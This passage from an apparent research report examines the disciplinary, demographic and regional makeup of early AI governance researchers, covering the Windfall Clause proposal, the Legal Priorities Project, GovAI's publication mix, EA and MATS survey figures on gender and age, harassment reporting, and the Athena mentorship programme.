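Philosophy and economics together come to 18.3 per cent, about half the combined figure for computer science and mathematics. Respondents could choose more than one field, yet the figures add up to only about 95 per cent, so they are probably shares of all answers rather than of respondents. If 100 people each chose two subjects and 20 of them chose philosophy, philosophy would receive 10 per cent of the 200 answers, although 20 per cent of the people had studied it. The proportion of effective altruists with some training in philosophy was therefore probably higher than 9.9 per cent. Philosophy is a small subject at most universities, so philosophers may well have been unusually common in the movement while still being far from a majority.

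The order of the leading subjects stayed much the same over the next two years. In the 2018 survey, Rethink Priorities again found computer science and mathematics at the top, with philosophy third and economics only one response behind it. In 2019, when 1,916 people answered the question, economics moved up to third and philosophy fell to fifth. Dullaghan (2019), in *EA Survey 2019 Series*, cautioned against reading much into the change, because the two subjects had been close the year before and the new sample seemed to include fewer philosophy students.

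*Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) covered a group closer to the founding cohort, people Open Philanthropy had selected because they were doing longtermist work or were interested in it. Sixty-eight per cent had studied a scientific or technical subject at university, a category that included biology, engineering and computer science but not economics. So at most 32 per cent could have studied philosophy or economics without also studying a scientific or technical subject. Rose thought the scientific share looked high for graduates of elite universities, since about 45 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2015 were taking such subjects, but based this comparison on ten minutes of research. The survey did not give separate figures for philosophy and economics. It grouped respondents by the work they seemed likely to do, including AI policy, but did not break down the education figures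 by group.

GovAI's researchers did not much resemble the respondents to any of these surveys. Computer scientists and mathematicians would probably be the largest group in a random selection of effective altruists. None of the seven GovAI researchers with a classified degree belongs to that group, although Zhang had a master's in statistics. Seven people are too few for a precise comparison, but the difference is unsurprising in a team that a political scientist built to study politics.

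### Presence, depth and seniority

The degrees show which subjects were present at GovAI, but not how many colleagues could check one another's work in a subject, who had the authority to set the research agenda, or whether anyone had used the knowledge outside a university. Political science was the strongest by most of these measures. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*, Dafoe had been a professor at Yale and had taught the final course in statistical methods for doctoral students in political science. Before turning to AI, Dafoe had spent years publishing on the causes of war, leaders' concern for their reputations and peace among democracies. In 2012 Dafoe also moderated an online discussion for the US National Intelligence Council's project on global trends to 2030.

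The group's expertise in political science covered only part of the discipline. Dafoe, Barnhart and Trager had all studied conflict between states, and much of that work used statistics or experiments. Zhang was an expert in public opinion and had also studied the politics of the US welfare state. Those skills suit questions about arms races or what voters think of AI. They are less useful for studying how regulators write rules or how officials buy software, which other political scientists do. The criticism that GovAI leaned heavily towards international relations is therefore stronger than the criticism that it was a group of philosophers.

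The table lists as many people from law as from political science, but those from law were less senior. O'Keefe came to GovAI through an internship. Flynn had a law degree but worked mainly on recruitment and management. Maas took a postdoctoral post at CSER in 2020. All three could read a statute or a treaty, and O'Keefe wrote GovAI reports on legal questions, but none had standing comparable to Dafoe's. A more senior lawyer could have put questions on the agenda from the beginning that the director might not think to ask.

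GovAI seems to have relied mostly on outsiders for economics. Korinek was an affiliate, and in 2020 GovAI held webinars with well-known economists, including Daron Acemoğlu and Joseph Stiglitz. The webinars gave staff access to these economists, but only for an hour or so at a time. A colleague in the same office can read a draft several times and point out that a whole project rests on a mistake. The critics were therefore probably wrong to describe GovAI as full of economists, and could more fairly have asked why it had so few.

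The main China specialists were Ding, Brian Tse and Sophie-Charlotte Fischer. Ding's newsletter had more than 6,000 subscribers by the end of 2019. Tse and Ulrike Franke each had the title "policy affiliate". Hiski Haukkala, who held a post at the University of Tampere in Finland, joined in 2019 as a "policy expert". GovAI clearly wanted knowledge of policy as well as academic training, but it often added that knowledge through affiliates, whose other employers had first claim on their time.

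FHI also favoured breadth over depth in its hiring. Sandberg says that applicants often seemed too focused on narrow topics and not interested enough in connecting their research with other people's. In response, FHI started a programme in 2018 that let promising young researchers spend two years at the institute. It also relied on contracts of two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that perhaps 30 per cent of the people hired were offered the chance to stay on. This let FHI take chances on unusual candidates. It must also have put off some established specialists, who would have had to leave a permanent post for a short contract at an institute that might have thought them too narrow.

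In 2020, the Faculty of Philosophy froze recruitment at FHI, which further limited GovAI's ability to hire senior people. Barnhart and Trager arrived that year as visitors. For 2021, GovAI planned to run its fellowship again, hire more researchers and work with doctoral students, "primarily in Oxford". Doctoral students were a practical way to bring in new subjects, because they were nearby and the university had already admitted them, but they lacked experience of running a ministry or taking a law through parliament. In the annual report for 2020, Dafoe wrote that researchers were so uncertain about the technical and geopolitical problem that they should acquire "a diverse portfolio of expertise", and that GovAI's work covered only a small fraction of it.

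## What was thin in law, government and regional knowledge, 2018 to 2022

GovAI's researchers and affiliates included lawyers, political scientists and China specialists, so their degrees are not enough to tell whether the founding cohort lacked expertise. GovAI's work is better evidence because it shows which questions the researchers could answer and which they had to leave to others.

### The Windfall Clause

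The group's most detailed legal proposal was the Windfall Clause, a binding promise by an AI company to donate part of its profits for the benefit of humanity if those profits become enormous. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues presented it in a conference paper, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), and O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues followed with a full report of the same title (2020). Companies would sign early, while each had a remote chance of making such profits and the promise cost them little. The threshold was an annual profit of about 1 per cent of gross world product, the combined output of every country, but small payments would begin at a tenth of that level. The rate would rise in bands, like income tax.

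| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of the profits in that band to donate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The report gives the example of a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The first $268 billion is exempt. The firm owes 1 per cent of the next $2.41 trillion, about $24 billion, and 20 per cent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion, for a total of $488 billion that year. But suppose that in 2019 the firm had only a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching that level, after which it would owe the same sum every year. With future payments discounted at 10 per cent a year, the expected cost of signing is about $649 million. Gilead Sciences, a drug company and the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave $414 million in that year alone.

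The phrase "windfall clause" comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In the podcast episode *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (Future of Life Institute, 2020), O'Keefe says that people at FHI had liked the idea for a while but had not acted on it because they were unsure whether company directors could lawfully agree to it. In the summer of 2018, about four years after the book was published, they gave the question to O'Keefe, then an intern there, who decided it was not "a particularly hard case". Flynn, a law graduate, was already at FHI but had other duties.

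The legal doubt concerned directors' duty to act in their company's best interests. Courts in Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, rarely second-guess an honest business decision, but they expect charitable gifts to be "reasonable". As a guide they use the tax code, which lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10 per cent of its taxable income. Payments under the clause could exceed that. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should look at the clause's expected cost on the day of signing, and they compare the clause to share options. The options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million, eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion. The grant looks far too generous in hindsight but was reasonable at the time.

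The report also considers a shareholder who sues when the payments begin. The time limit for such claims is normally three years and would start when the clause was signed, so the shareholder would probably be too late. The report thus thoroughly answers the question that had held FHI back, at least for American law, though it concedes that a court might depart from precedent for such an unusual contract.

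O'Keefe and colleagues were much less sure that a company would pay. A firm might book its profits in a subsidiary, so they suggested the clause cover the whole corporate group. It might pay the money out as dividends first, but the law requires it to allow for its debts before doing so. It might also sell its AI to a firm that had not signed the clause. The sale price would count as profit, so the shareholders would gain only if the buyer paid more than the technology was worth to the seller. They expected other loopholes to remain and left drafting and testing an actual clause to later work.

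In his 2020 critique, *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the OpenAI researcher wrote that a company with annual profits of $11 trillion could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause for one year. That figure is too high for the bands above, under which the company would owe about $1.7 trillion in a $268 trillion world economy, but the company would still have a huge incentive to look for a loophole.

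A law student did much of the later work on enforcement, setting out to test the clause in seven common-law jurisdictions. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* considers what an English court could do if a company broke its promise before it had made any windfall profits. To set damages, the normal remedy, the judge would have to estimate how likely the profits had been. English courts award nothing for a chance that is no more than "remote speculation". A judge may therefore refuse damages because a windfall is so unlikely, which is also why directors may sign the clause.

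The court also could not always order the company to keep its promise, because it will not make a company break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith. A firm about to receive a windfall could decide that it preferred a modest risk of damages to a certain payment, and break the promise. The student suggests promising a special class of shares instead of cash, since English courts are more willing to enforce a promise of something unique.

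A companion post, *England & Wales & Windfalls*, finds no problem with directors' duties but raises one about competition law. If several companies signed and publicised the fact, the British regulator might treat the clause as a concerted practice, which would make it void. The post calls this unlikely but still advises companies not to advertise that they have signed. O'Keefe and colleagues had hoped companies would make their commitment public, because this would encourage other developers to work for the common good. A specialist in competition law might have spotted this conflict at the start. The student recommended getting an opinion from an experienced commercial barrister and shelved the project in 2023.

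Other writers asked whether the clause would be good policy even if companies kept to it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines the clause as a way to make competition between AI companies safer. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the clause would mainly benefit the companies' managers, concentrate power in their hands and make competition more dangerous.

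### The Legal Priorities Project

Some of the movement's lawyers also thought law needed more attention. According to *Introducing the Legal Priorities Project*, the idea for a separate organisation arose in the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in autumn 2018, a few months after O'Keefe's internship. The Legal Priorities Project announced itself in August 2020. Christoph Winter, of Harvard and the Mexican university ITAM, founded it with O'Keefe, Eric Martínez and Jonas Schuett, and led it.

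The founders described their work as a branch of global priorities research, the study of which problems most deserve attention. That field drew on philosophy and economics, and they wanted to add law. They planned to work out which problems legal scholars should study and then study them, beginning with advanced AI, synthetic biology, extreme climate change and the design of institutions. Their agenda, *Legal Priorities Research*, argues that legal scholarship had neglected this kind of priority-setting. So people inside the movement had noticed the gap in law by 2018, well before most of the published criticism.

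The Legal Priorities Project recruited from circles it already knew. Its announcement describes a "mission-aligned core team", funded by Ben Delo on the advice of Effective Giving, which advises philanthropists. When a reader suggested approaching new law graduates whose firms had postponed their start dates because of the pandemic, the project replied that it was limiting its search for collaborators while it built a reputation for good work. In its annual report for 2022, it still hoped to hire a senior researcher with a background in US law to work on risks from AI. In a 2023 advertisement for its summer fellowship, reposted as *About The Legal Priorities Project* (LatestLaws), it said that rapid advances had led it to concentrate more on AI. It later became the Institute for Law and AI.

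### Waiting for strategic clarity

The shortage of practical policy work was partly deliberate. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, Flynn reported a wide consensus that, a few safe recommendations aside, the community should not propose concrete policy too early. Five questions illustrated how little anyone knew:

- whether intellectual property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser
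- whether there should be a national AI laboratory
- whether governments should spend more on AI research
- how to regulate lethal autonomous weapons
- whether developers should be strictly liable for accidents, meaning liable even when they had not been careless

Flynn thought that general political instincts were a poor guide to such questions, even if they had worked well elsewhere, and that it was better to wait. The career guide *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation* similarly advises newcomers to spend their first years learning, meeting people and doing research "rather than pushing for a specific proposal". It cites the unilateralist's curse, which is that when many people can each act alone, the one who most overrates an idea is likely to act on it, even if all the others hold back. In *AI policy is important, but we don't really know where to begin*, one reader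 of Flynn's post found the argument broadly correct but thought at least one more policy was worth starting on.

Flynn did not expect the wait to last for ever, and warned that there might be only a very narrow window in which to act. Flynn advised people to seek positions of influence, but they would still need something to propose once they got there. Many areas of concrete policy research, as well as lobbying, were "necessarily on hold", Flynn wrote.

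GovAI did not follow this rule strictly. In 2019 it led a joint response to a US government request for advice on AI standards, and in 2020 it sent recommendations to the European Commission on its AI white paper. Three of its researchers published an article warning that export controls were a poor tool for AI unless governments used them carefully.

In 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI an everyday political issue, US senators held hearings and forums on regulating it, and EU negotiators were settling rules for general-purpose models. Legislators needed to know who would enforce a rule, which systems it would cover and what the penalties would be. Flynn's five questions are a rough test of how well earlier research had prepared for this work. GovAI's publication lists for 2019 and 2020, which include short articles and affiliates' work, contain a preliminary paper on companies' intellectual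 property strategies and an article on arms control for military AI. Sophie-Charlotte Fischer proposed a politically neutral hub for basic AI research, which is relevant to the question about a national laboratory. No title in the lists is about liability for accidents or the level of public research funding.

The series *An Activist View of AI Governance* blames the field's preference for research. Its author, an advocate, estimates that there were three AI governance researchers for every advocate, and considers most of their research too abstract to help much in politics. The author accepts that a new field needs some abstract work, but thinks this one had largely finished it. *The bottleneck is political will, not research*, a post from 2026, argues that the field should judge its work by "minds moved, not by clever papers". Its author runs a think tank that does this kind of persuasion,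 and warns readers to discount the argument accordingly. If a lack of political will was the main obstacle, having draft bills ready in 2023 would have made less difference than the series suggests.

People who favoured waiting can argue that a bill drafted in 2017 would have fitted the AI of 2023 badly, because large language models were not yet the leading technology. They can add that bad early laws might have done lasting harm, and that nobody can know what would have happened if the field had lobbied sooner. These are stronger arguments against lobbying than against drafting. Researchers could have written a liability rule or a plan for a regulator, kept it unpublished and revised it as the technology changed. The Windfall Clause shows that detailed work did not require a campaign. O'Keefe and colleagues published it to start a discussion, and wrote that they were "not very confident"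 that companies ought to adopt it.

### China and other regions

The criticism that the field lacked regional knowledge is weakest for China. Jeffrey Ding's chapter in a 2019 book on AI and the global order compares China's AI strategy with its earlier science and technology plans, and discusses what might stop it from achieving its aims. Ding's newsletter, *ChinAI*, publishes English translations of Chinese writing on AI. In 2019 Ding and Helen Toner testified to the US Congress about AI in China.

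Brian Tse, who became a policy affiliate that year, focused more on cooperation. Tse gave a talk in San Francisco on how better coordination with China could reduce the risks of AI. Tse and Li Hui also edited a review of the year in AI governance, with contributions from 50 experts at 44 institutions. In 2020 Ding, Tse, Fischer and Chris Byrd published a syllabus on China's AI development.

This knowledge did not reach every project that needed it. The Windfall Clause report includes two pages on Chinese company law, with a footnote saying that none of its authors was an expert in the subject and that the analysis was "preliminary and cursory". Neither Ding nor Tse is among the twelve people thanked in the acknowledgements for comments and other help. Both specialised in China's AI policy, not its company law, but they might have known whom to ask.

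GovAI published far less on other regions. Its lists for the two years contain one submission on EU policy (the response to the white paper) and an affiliate's article on the decline of the powers that keep order within Europe. No title mentions India, Africa or Latin America. The lists cover only GovAI, and CSER or CSET may have covered places that it did not. A region's absence from the titles also doesn't mean that nobody had been there. Flynn's biography at FHI mentions work for public interest organisations in Kenya, Liberia, India and Ethiopia, among other countries, but Flynn's job in Oxford made little use of it. In *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause*, the law student who tested the clause covers only common-law countries and asks other lawyers in the movement to deal with countries such as Germany and France.

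### GovAI's publications in 2019 and 2020

The table below covers every work GovAI listed as a major report, academic publication or technical report for the two years. It leaves out opinion articles, talks and the separate list of affiliates' publications. Five papers appear on both years' lists and count once, under 2019, which leaves 25 works. The classification relies on each work's title and GovAI's summary.

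| Main method | 2019 | 2020 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual or theoretical argument | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Surveys, experiments or statistics | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Legal analysis | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Study of a particular standard, rule or technique | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Historical comparison | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Study of one country's AI policy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **All publications** | **13** | **12** | **25** |

Four of the 25 are about the United States, one is about China, and the other 20 are not about any particular country. Some could be classified differently. For example, a report on national security and competition law relies on historical precedents but counts here as legal analysis, and The Windfall Clause counts as having no region, although its legal argument is mostly American.

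Conceptual work is the largest group, as expected in a field that had made disentanglement its priority, but it is not a majority. Law has a fair share with four works, but O'Keefe was the lead or only author of three of them. None of the 25 summaries describes a draft law or regulation. The five empirical works contain little about how governments handle AI. Two report the same survey of 2,000 Americans, and the other three are about conflict between states, not AI.

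### Other explanations for the gaps

A narrow founding group is one possible reason for these gaps. Others are that the subject was new, the staff was small, and funders had their own priorities. Each would produce a somewhat different pattern of gaps.

The newness of the subject could explain why the question of enforcing the Windfall Clause went unanswered, since no court had seen such a contract. It does not explain the delay over directors' duties, a question that depended on established Delaware law and that O'Keefe found fairly easy. In that case, FHI lacked a person to do the research.

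Funders' priorities partly explain the choice of topics. *FHI Report*, a post introducing the Windfall Clause to effective altruists, says that most of the movement's resources for AI had gone to work on the risk of extinction. It therefore has to argue that a future in which AI mainly benefits a few people would also be a lasting loss. Donors who cared most about the arrival of very powerful AI had reason to favour work on the United States and China, where the leading developers were, over work on Africa or Latin America. The growth of the Legal Priorities Project after Delo funded it also suggests that money mattered, although the students at Harvard had the idea before the funding came.

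The small staff best explains how much was missing. Seven core researchers in 2019 and nine in 2020 could not have covered every legal system and region, whatever their backgrounds. Staff size is a weaker explanation for which subjects they did cover. Dafoe co-authored all three papers on conflict between states, a subject Dafoe had studied for years before turning to AI. Academics often publish old projects long after they have moved on, so GovAI may never have chosen these papers over work on AI. Even so, the director's existing interests took up some of a very small group's time, and a director with a background in legislation or regulation would probably have brought different unfinished work.

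## Gender, age, race and education in the surveys, 2014 to 2024

Critics also describe the founding cohort as young and mostly male. Degrees and publication lists don't show whether this is accurate, and no governance institute appears to have published the gender, age or ethnicity of its staff. Most of the available figures describe two related groups, the effective altruism movement as a whole and technical AI safety researchers.

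### The EA Survey

Rethink Priorities runs the EA Survey every year or two. Respondents choose to take it after seeing a link in places such as the EA Newsletter or Facebook, so they are not a random sample. The effective altruism movement has no membership list, and *EA Survey 2020* explains that nobody can tell how well the survey represents the movement because its true composition is unknown. The survey team suspects that people who are only loosely involved are less likely to respond.

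| Year | Men | Women | White | Median age | Top-ranked universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 75.9% | 22.5% | – | 25 | – |
| 2015 | 73.8% | 24.2% | – | 26 | – |
| 2017 | 71.8% | 26.1% | 88.5% | 27 | – |
| 2018 | 67.9% | 29.8% | 83.4% | 28 | – |
| 2019 | 70.2% | 27.5% | 80.5% | 28 | 7.7% took a first degree at Oxford or Cambridge |
| 2020 | 70.5% | 26.5% | 81.5% | 27 | 8.7% attended Oxford or Cambridge |
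| 2022 | 66.2% | 29.3% | 78.0% | 29 | – |
| 2024 | 68.8% | 26.3% | 75.0% | 31 | About 30% attended a top-25 university, almost 80% a top-200 one |

A dash marks a year without a comparable figure. The 2024 university figures cover only the 1,652 people who named a university.

Men's share fell by about seven points over the decade. The whole fall came by 2018, and the small rises and falls since then mean little. For example, men's share rose by 2.6 points between 2022 and 2024, but the number of people answering the gender question dropped from 3,245 to 1,916, so a change in who responded could explain the rise.

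In 2020 respondents could tick several ethnic categories. About 83 per cent ticked "White", and 76 per cent ticked only "White", which the 2020 report used as its headline figure. The series in the table, which apparently treats mixed answers differently, shows a drop of 6.5 points between 2020 and 2024. Comparing the 2020 headline figure with the 75 per cent of 2024 misleadingly suggests almost no change. It is unclear what a representative figure would be, because respondents live in many countries with different populations.

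Critics are right that the movement is young. In 2020 about 80 per cent of respondents were under 35, and people over 34 were a smaller group in the survey than women or people who were not white. The typical respondent had become involved at 24. The median age rose by only six years between 2014 and 2024, because new members tend to be younger than existing ones. Researchers at the governance institutes were probably somewhat older than the 2020 median of 27, since few people finish a doctorate much before that age.

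Respondents also came disproportionately from educated families. In 2020, 17.2 per cent were the first generation of their family to attend university. Among those living in the United States, the share was 11.5 per cent, compared with 33 per cent of American students in 2011–12. Rethink Priorities notes that Harvard's share is about 15 per cent, so the movement resembles the elite universities where it has recruited most heavily.

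In the 2024 survey, 12.8 per cent of highly engaged respondents gave government and policy as their main career strategy, compared with 7.2 per cent of less engaged respondents. This category covers policy on every cause, not just AI. Women seemed slightly more likely than men to choose it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Alignment researchers and applicants

Technical AI safety is much more male than the wider effective altruism movement. In 2024 AE Studio, a company that does its own research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), surveyed about 125 technical alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists who did other work. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports almost nine men to each woman among the researchers and about two to one among the effective altruists. Most of the researchers were under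 30, while most of the effective altruists were over 30.

AE Studio recruited respondents through posts on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, and promised to donate $40 for each eligible reply. Researchers had to have current grant funding, and effective altruists had to spend more than five hours a week on a particular cause. In a comment on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the EA Survey's team disputed the findings about which causes effective altruists favour, arguing that its own samples were much larger and drew on more of the movement. The two surveys found similar gender splits. AE Studio's ratio of two men to each woman is equivalent to 67 per cent men, and the EA Survey's figure for the same year was 68.8 per cent.

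Neither of AE Studio's samples measures governance staff separately. One consists of technical researchers, and the other could include people working on AI policy but pools them with people from more than ten cause areas.

MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, has figures for several stages of entry. The table shows them beside AE Studio's.

| Group | Men to each woman | Men's share |
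|---|---|---|
| MATS mentors, winter 2023–24 | 12 | 92% |
| Alignment researchers, AE Studio 2024 | 9 | 90% |
| MATS applicants, winter 2023–24 | 4.6 | 82% |
| MATS scholars (participants), winter 2023–24 | 4 | 80% |
| MATS applicants, summer 2024 | 2.6 | 72% |
| Effective altruists, AE Studio 2024 | 2 | 67% |

Newcomers to the field were less male than those already in it, and the makeup of the applicant pool changed considerably from one round to the next. AE Studio reanalyzed its data and found a similar but weaker pattern. Among researchers with under six months' experience, there seem to have been about five men for every woman, but this group was small.

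MATS also compared the interests of 719 applicants to its summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programmes who had given their gender. Interest in AI governance skewed most towards women, and interest in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the inner workings of AI models, skewed most towards men. MATS suggested that the applicants' earlier training might explain this. It said that men make up about 80 per cent of software engineers and physicists, and women about 60 per cent of people in the humanities.

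MATS compared the percentage of women who chose each subject with the percentage of men who did, so most of the applicants interested in governance may still have been men. For example, if 72 men and 28 women applied, and 20 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women chose governance, women would be twice as likely to choose it, but the group would contain about 14 men and 11 women. The applicants also came several years after the founding cohort and were applying to a programme known mainly for technical research.

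### The nearest survey of governance experts

A survey that GovAI ran in spring 2023 comes closest to covering the governance institutes. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked leading experts what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Of the 92 experts they invited, 51 replied. Men's and women's answers did not differ significantly, either overall or on any of the 50 practices. However, the groups were small, and Schuett and colleagues warn that tests on so few people can miss real differences.

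About half of the respondents worked at AI companies, 13 in academia and 13 at think tanks or non-profits, so the sample contains few people from institutes like GovAI. The survey's seven authors, all at GovAI, chose whom to invite and acknowledge that their list probably favoured people they knew. This bias is a flaw in a survey of the whole field, but it matters less for the founding cohort, because the people GovAI knew in 2023 probably included many of its earlier colleagues and collaborators.

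The list also favoured senior people, and the survey took place two years after the founding period, by which time the field may have changed. Schuett and colleagues asked only about gender and place of work, so their survey cannot test the charge that people in the field were young, white or educated at elite universities.

People who answer a voluntary survey can differ from those who ignore it. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed authors from two machine-learning conferences and compared 406 respondents with 399 randomly chosen non-respondents. Women were 5.4 per cent of the respondents and 10.0 per cent of the non-respondents, so the replies alone substantially understated the share of women. The 41 experts who did not answer GovAI's survey might also differ from the 51 who did, in either direction.

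### How an imbalance builds up

An institute may have a shortage of women because fewer women than men hear of the field, or because women who do are less likely than men to apply, to be hired if they apply, or to stay if hired. Modest differences at each of these four points can add up to a large one.

Suppose 100,000 men and 100,000 women are suited to the work. Of the men, 10 per cent hear of the field, 20 per cent of those apply, employers hire 10 per cent of the applicants, and 80 per cent of those hired are still there three years later. At every stage, a woman's chance is 80 per cent of a man's.

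| Stage | Men | Women | Men's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to the work | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50% |
| Hear of the field | 10,000 | 8,000 | 56% |
| Apply | 2,000 | 1,280 | 61% |
| Get a job | 200 | 102 | 66% |
| Stay three years | 160 | 66 | 71% |

Men's share in the last row is about the same as in the EA Survey, although no single stage looks very unequal. A survey of people at work captures only that row. It would give the same result if three of the stages were perfectly even and a woman's chance at the fourth were about 41 per cent of a man's. If hiring were fair and nothing else changed, men would still make up 66 per cent of those who stayed.

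There is good evidence that the people who hear of AI safety are already mostly men. The conference authors in the 2017 survey came from the profession that supplies many alignment researchers, and at most about a tenth of them were women. AE Studio's ratio of nine men to one woman is therefore roughly what we would expect if alignment research drew on machine learning without favouring either sex. The imbalance in AI work generally has lasted. Electronic Specifier's *What price do we pay if women aren’t helping to build AI?* cites LinkedIn figures showing that women made up 26 per cent of people hired into AI roles in the United States in 2025, against 50 per cent of those hired into other jobs. CIO Dive, covering the same analysis, reports that the gap is widest in leadership.

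This explanation is less convincing for governance, which also draws on law, politics and the humanities. But the institutes found many of their junior staff through effective altruism, which was about 70 per cent male in 2020. Recruiting from the movement could have made the institutes mostly male even if they treated every candidate fairly. The movement itself was mostly male partly because of how people heard of it. 80,000 Hours aimed at graduates of top universities and used computer science as its example of a typical applicant's subject.

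The best evidence on who applies comes from MATS, where men's share of applicants fell by ten percentage points between the winter of 2023–24 and the following summer. This suggests that the mix of applicants can shift faster than the mix of people already in the field. The figures do not show whether MATS advertised differently or whether other people had become interested. GovAI's advertisement for its *Summer Fellowship 2025* "especially" encouraged applications from women, gender minorities and people of colour.

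MATS is also the only source of early figures on who is chosen. In winter 2023–24 women were about 18 per cent of applicants and 20 per cent of scholars, so selection did not reduce their share, but these figures cover only one round of a technical programme. The evidence for governance jobs in the founding period is only indirect, such as Sandberg's account of Oxford's appointment rules blocking some people from under-represented groups, and the reliance on personal recommendation.

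In both the 2022 and 2024 EA Surveys, respondents who had joined the movement more recently included more women and fewer white people than those who had joined earlier. Recruitment may have broadened, or women may have been leaving faster than men, making the earlier cohorts more male than when they joined. The surveys cannot separate these explanations because people who left do not fill them in. Rethink Priorities saw the same difficulty with age in 2020. Older respondents were less engaged on average, and it speculated that they were more likely to drift away from a community made up mostly of people in their twenties.

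### Reports of harassment

In February 2023 TIME published accounts from seven women connected with effective altruism of misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. Its reporter spoke to more than 30 people in or around the movement and checked the women's accounts against documents and other people's recollections. Much of the alleged abuse took place in the San Francisco Bay Area. Several women blamed a social scene where people worked, lived and slept together, and where men who controlled career opportunities approached younger women. Many spoke anonymously because so few people and organisations controlled the best jobs. A month later Bloomberg, which had interviewed eight women, reported that harassment and abuse were "distressingly common" among effective altruists, AI safety researchers and rationalists, an overlapping community devoted to clear reasoning.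 *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg* reproduces part of the article.

A staff member at the Centre for Effective Altruism told TIME of roughly 20 complaints a year over seven years, some about uncomfortable comments and some much more serious. She acknowledged that harassment had occurred but doubted that the movement was responsible. She said it was hard to tell whether such problems were more common there than elsewhere because there was no list of the movement's members. The number of complaints can't be used to determine this either, because it depends on how easy it is to complain as well as on how much misconduct there is.

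The reports are nevertheless relevant to recruitment, because newcomers to AI governance often found work through the movement's events. A woman who avoided those events because of how men had treated her there would also have missed news of jobs. TIME does not estimate how many women this affected, but one woman it interviewed said the treatment of women was part of why she had moved away from the movement.

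The Centre for Effective Altruism began its own inquiry, described in *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women*. The project's lead was open to finding that things were "really bad" and also to finding that no major change was needed. The team planned to use EA Survey data, conference feedback and the complaints it had received. It later conducted about 40 interviews but does not seem to have published the results. At the Centre's request, the EA Survey's team then sent out a separate questionnaire on harassment and gender, which Moss (2023) announced that December in *Announcing Surveys on Community Health, Causes, and Harassment*.

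A later first-person account, *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, describes harassment by a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism, followed by two independent legal reviews and a settlement. It gives one side of the case and concerns a workplace, where an employer has more control over people's conduct than the movement has over a private party.

### Athena

One attempt to bring more women into the field was Athena (2023), a mentorship programme for women and people of other marginalised genders who wanted to do technical AI safety research. The first round, which began in January 2024, was planned as a week together in Oxford followed by remote work with an established researcher. Athena also offered help finding jobs and grants afterwards. It was not a governance programme, but it aimed to give governments a wider range of technical advisers.

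Its announcement listed obstacles that women might face, including bias, family obligations, isolation and unwanted romantic advances from male colleagues. It also argued that diverse teams find better solutions and that women benefit from learning together, and cited research for both points.

A commenter looked up the four sources and found them weak. One was a magazine article about male researchers who had overlooked women's needs, such as in designing seat belts and testing drugs. The commenter thought this had little bearing on technical alignment, since AI systems are neither male nor female. Another was a study of a single project group of seven women, which had no control group and in which the researcher took part. A third followed 74 women in a science programme, and its main positive result was that they liked it. The last was a quotation from the charity Oxfam with no supporting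 evidence.

Another reader suggested that teams made up mostly of men might overlook effects on women when choosing what to study, as the designers of seat belts had. A woman with five years' experience as an AI safety researcher saw no reason why a researcher's background should matter in fundamental work, such as interpretability, but thought it could help a great deal with questions about how AI affects different groups of people. Governance consists largely of such questions, so by her reasoning the case for diverse backgrounds is stronger there than in most of the work Athena supported.

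Several supporters preferred a simpler argument, that AI safety needed everyone it could get. If capable women felt unwelcome, the field was losing researchers, whether or not mixed teams had better ideas. This argument does not depend on the disputed studies, but it requires evidence that something was keeping women out. One sceptic cited a large review of research on bias in academic science, which found that hiring in male-dominated subjects tended to favour women. A critic replied that the review had examined six areas and found parity in three, an advantage for women in one and for men in two. The critic added that the review had not considered sexual harassment, the cause of most of the complaints in effective altruism.

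The woman researcher also described an experience that hiring statistics would miss. For a time, she wrote, it had felt as if every senior researcher she approached for mentorship tried to date her, then avoided her when she refused. Most had been respectful, and each approach might have seemed harmless to the man making it, but together they deprived her of mentors, with "serious career consequences". She had also noticed many more women among researchers who had joined in the previous two years than among those who had joined five or more years earlier, and thought the problem might already be easing.

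Athena's founder replied that the programme was based mainly on interviews with women in alignment and effective altruism, and regretted giving the papers so much prominence. The founder wrote that the programme would have to be judged by its results, and a reader asked what would count as success or failure.

Thirteen people took part in Athena's first round. On Manifund, a website where projects seek funding, the founder reported positive feedback but had not directly asked participants what they would have done without the programme. Positive feedback is much the same kind of evidence that the commenter had criticised in the study of 74 women. Following up applicants who narrowly missed a place would be a better test, though with 13 participants it could detect only a very large effect. Athena continued, and *AI Alignment Mentorship Program for Women (Fall 2025)* (2025) invited applications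 for ten weeks of remote mentoring.

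## Political and moral outlook, 2014 to 2024

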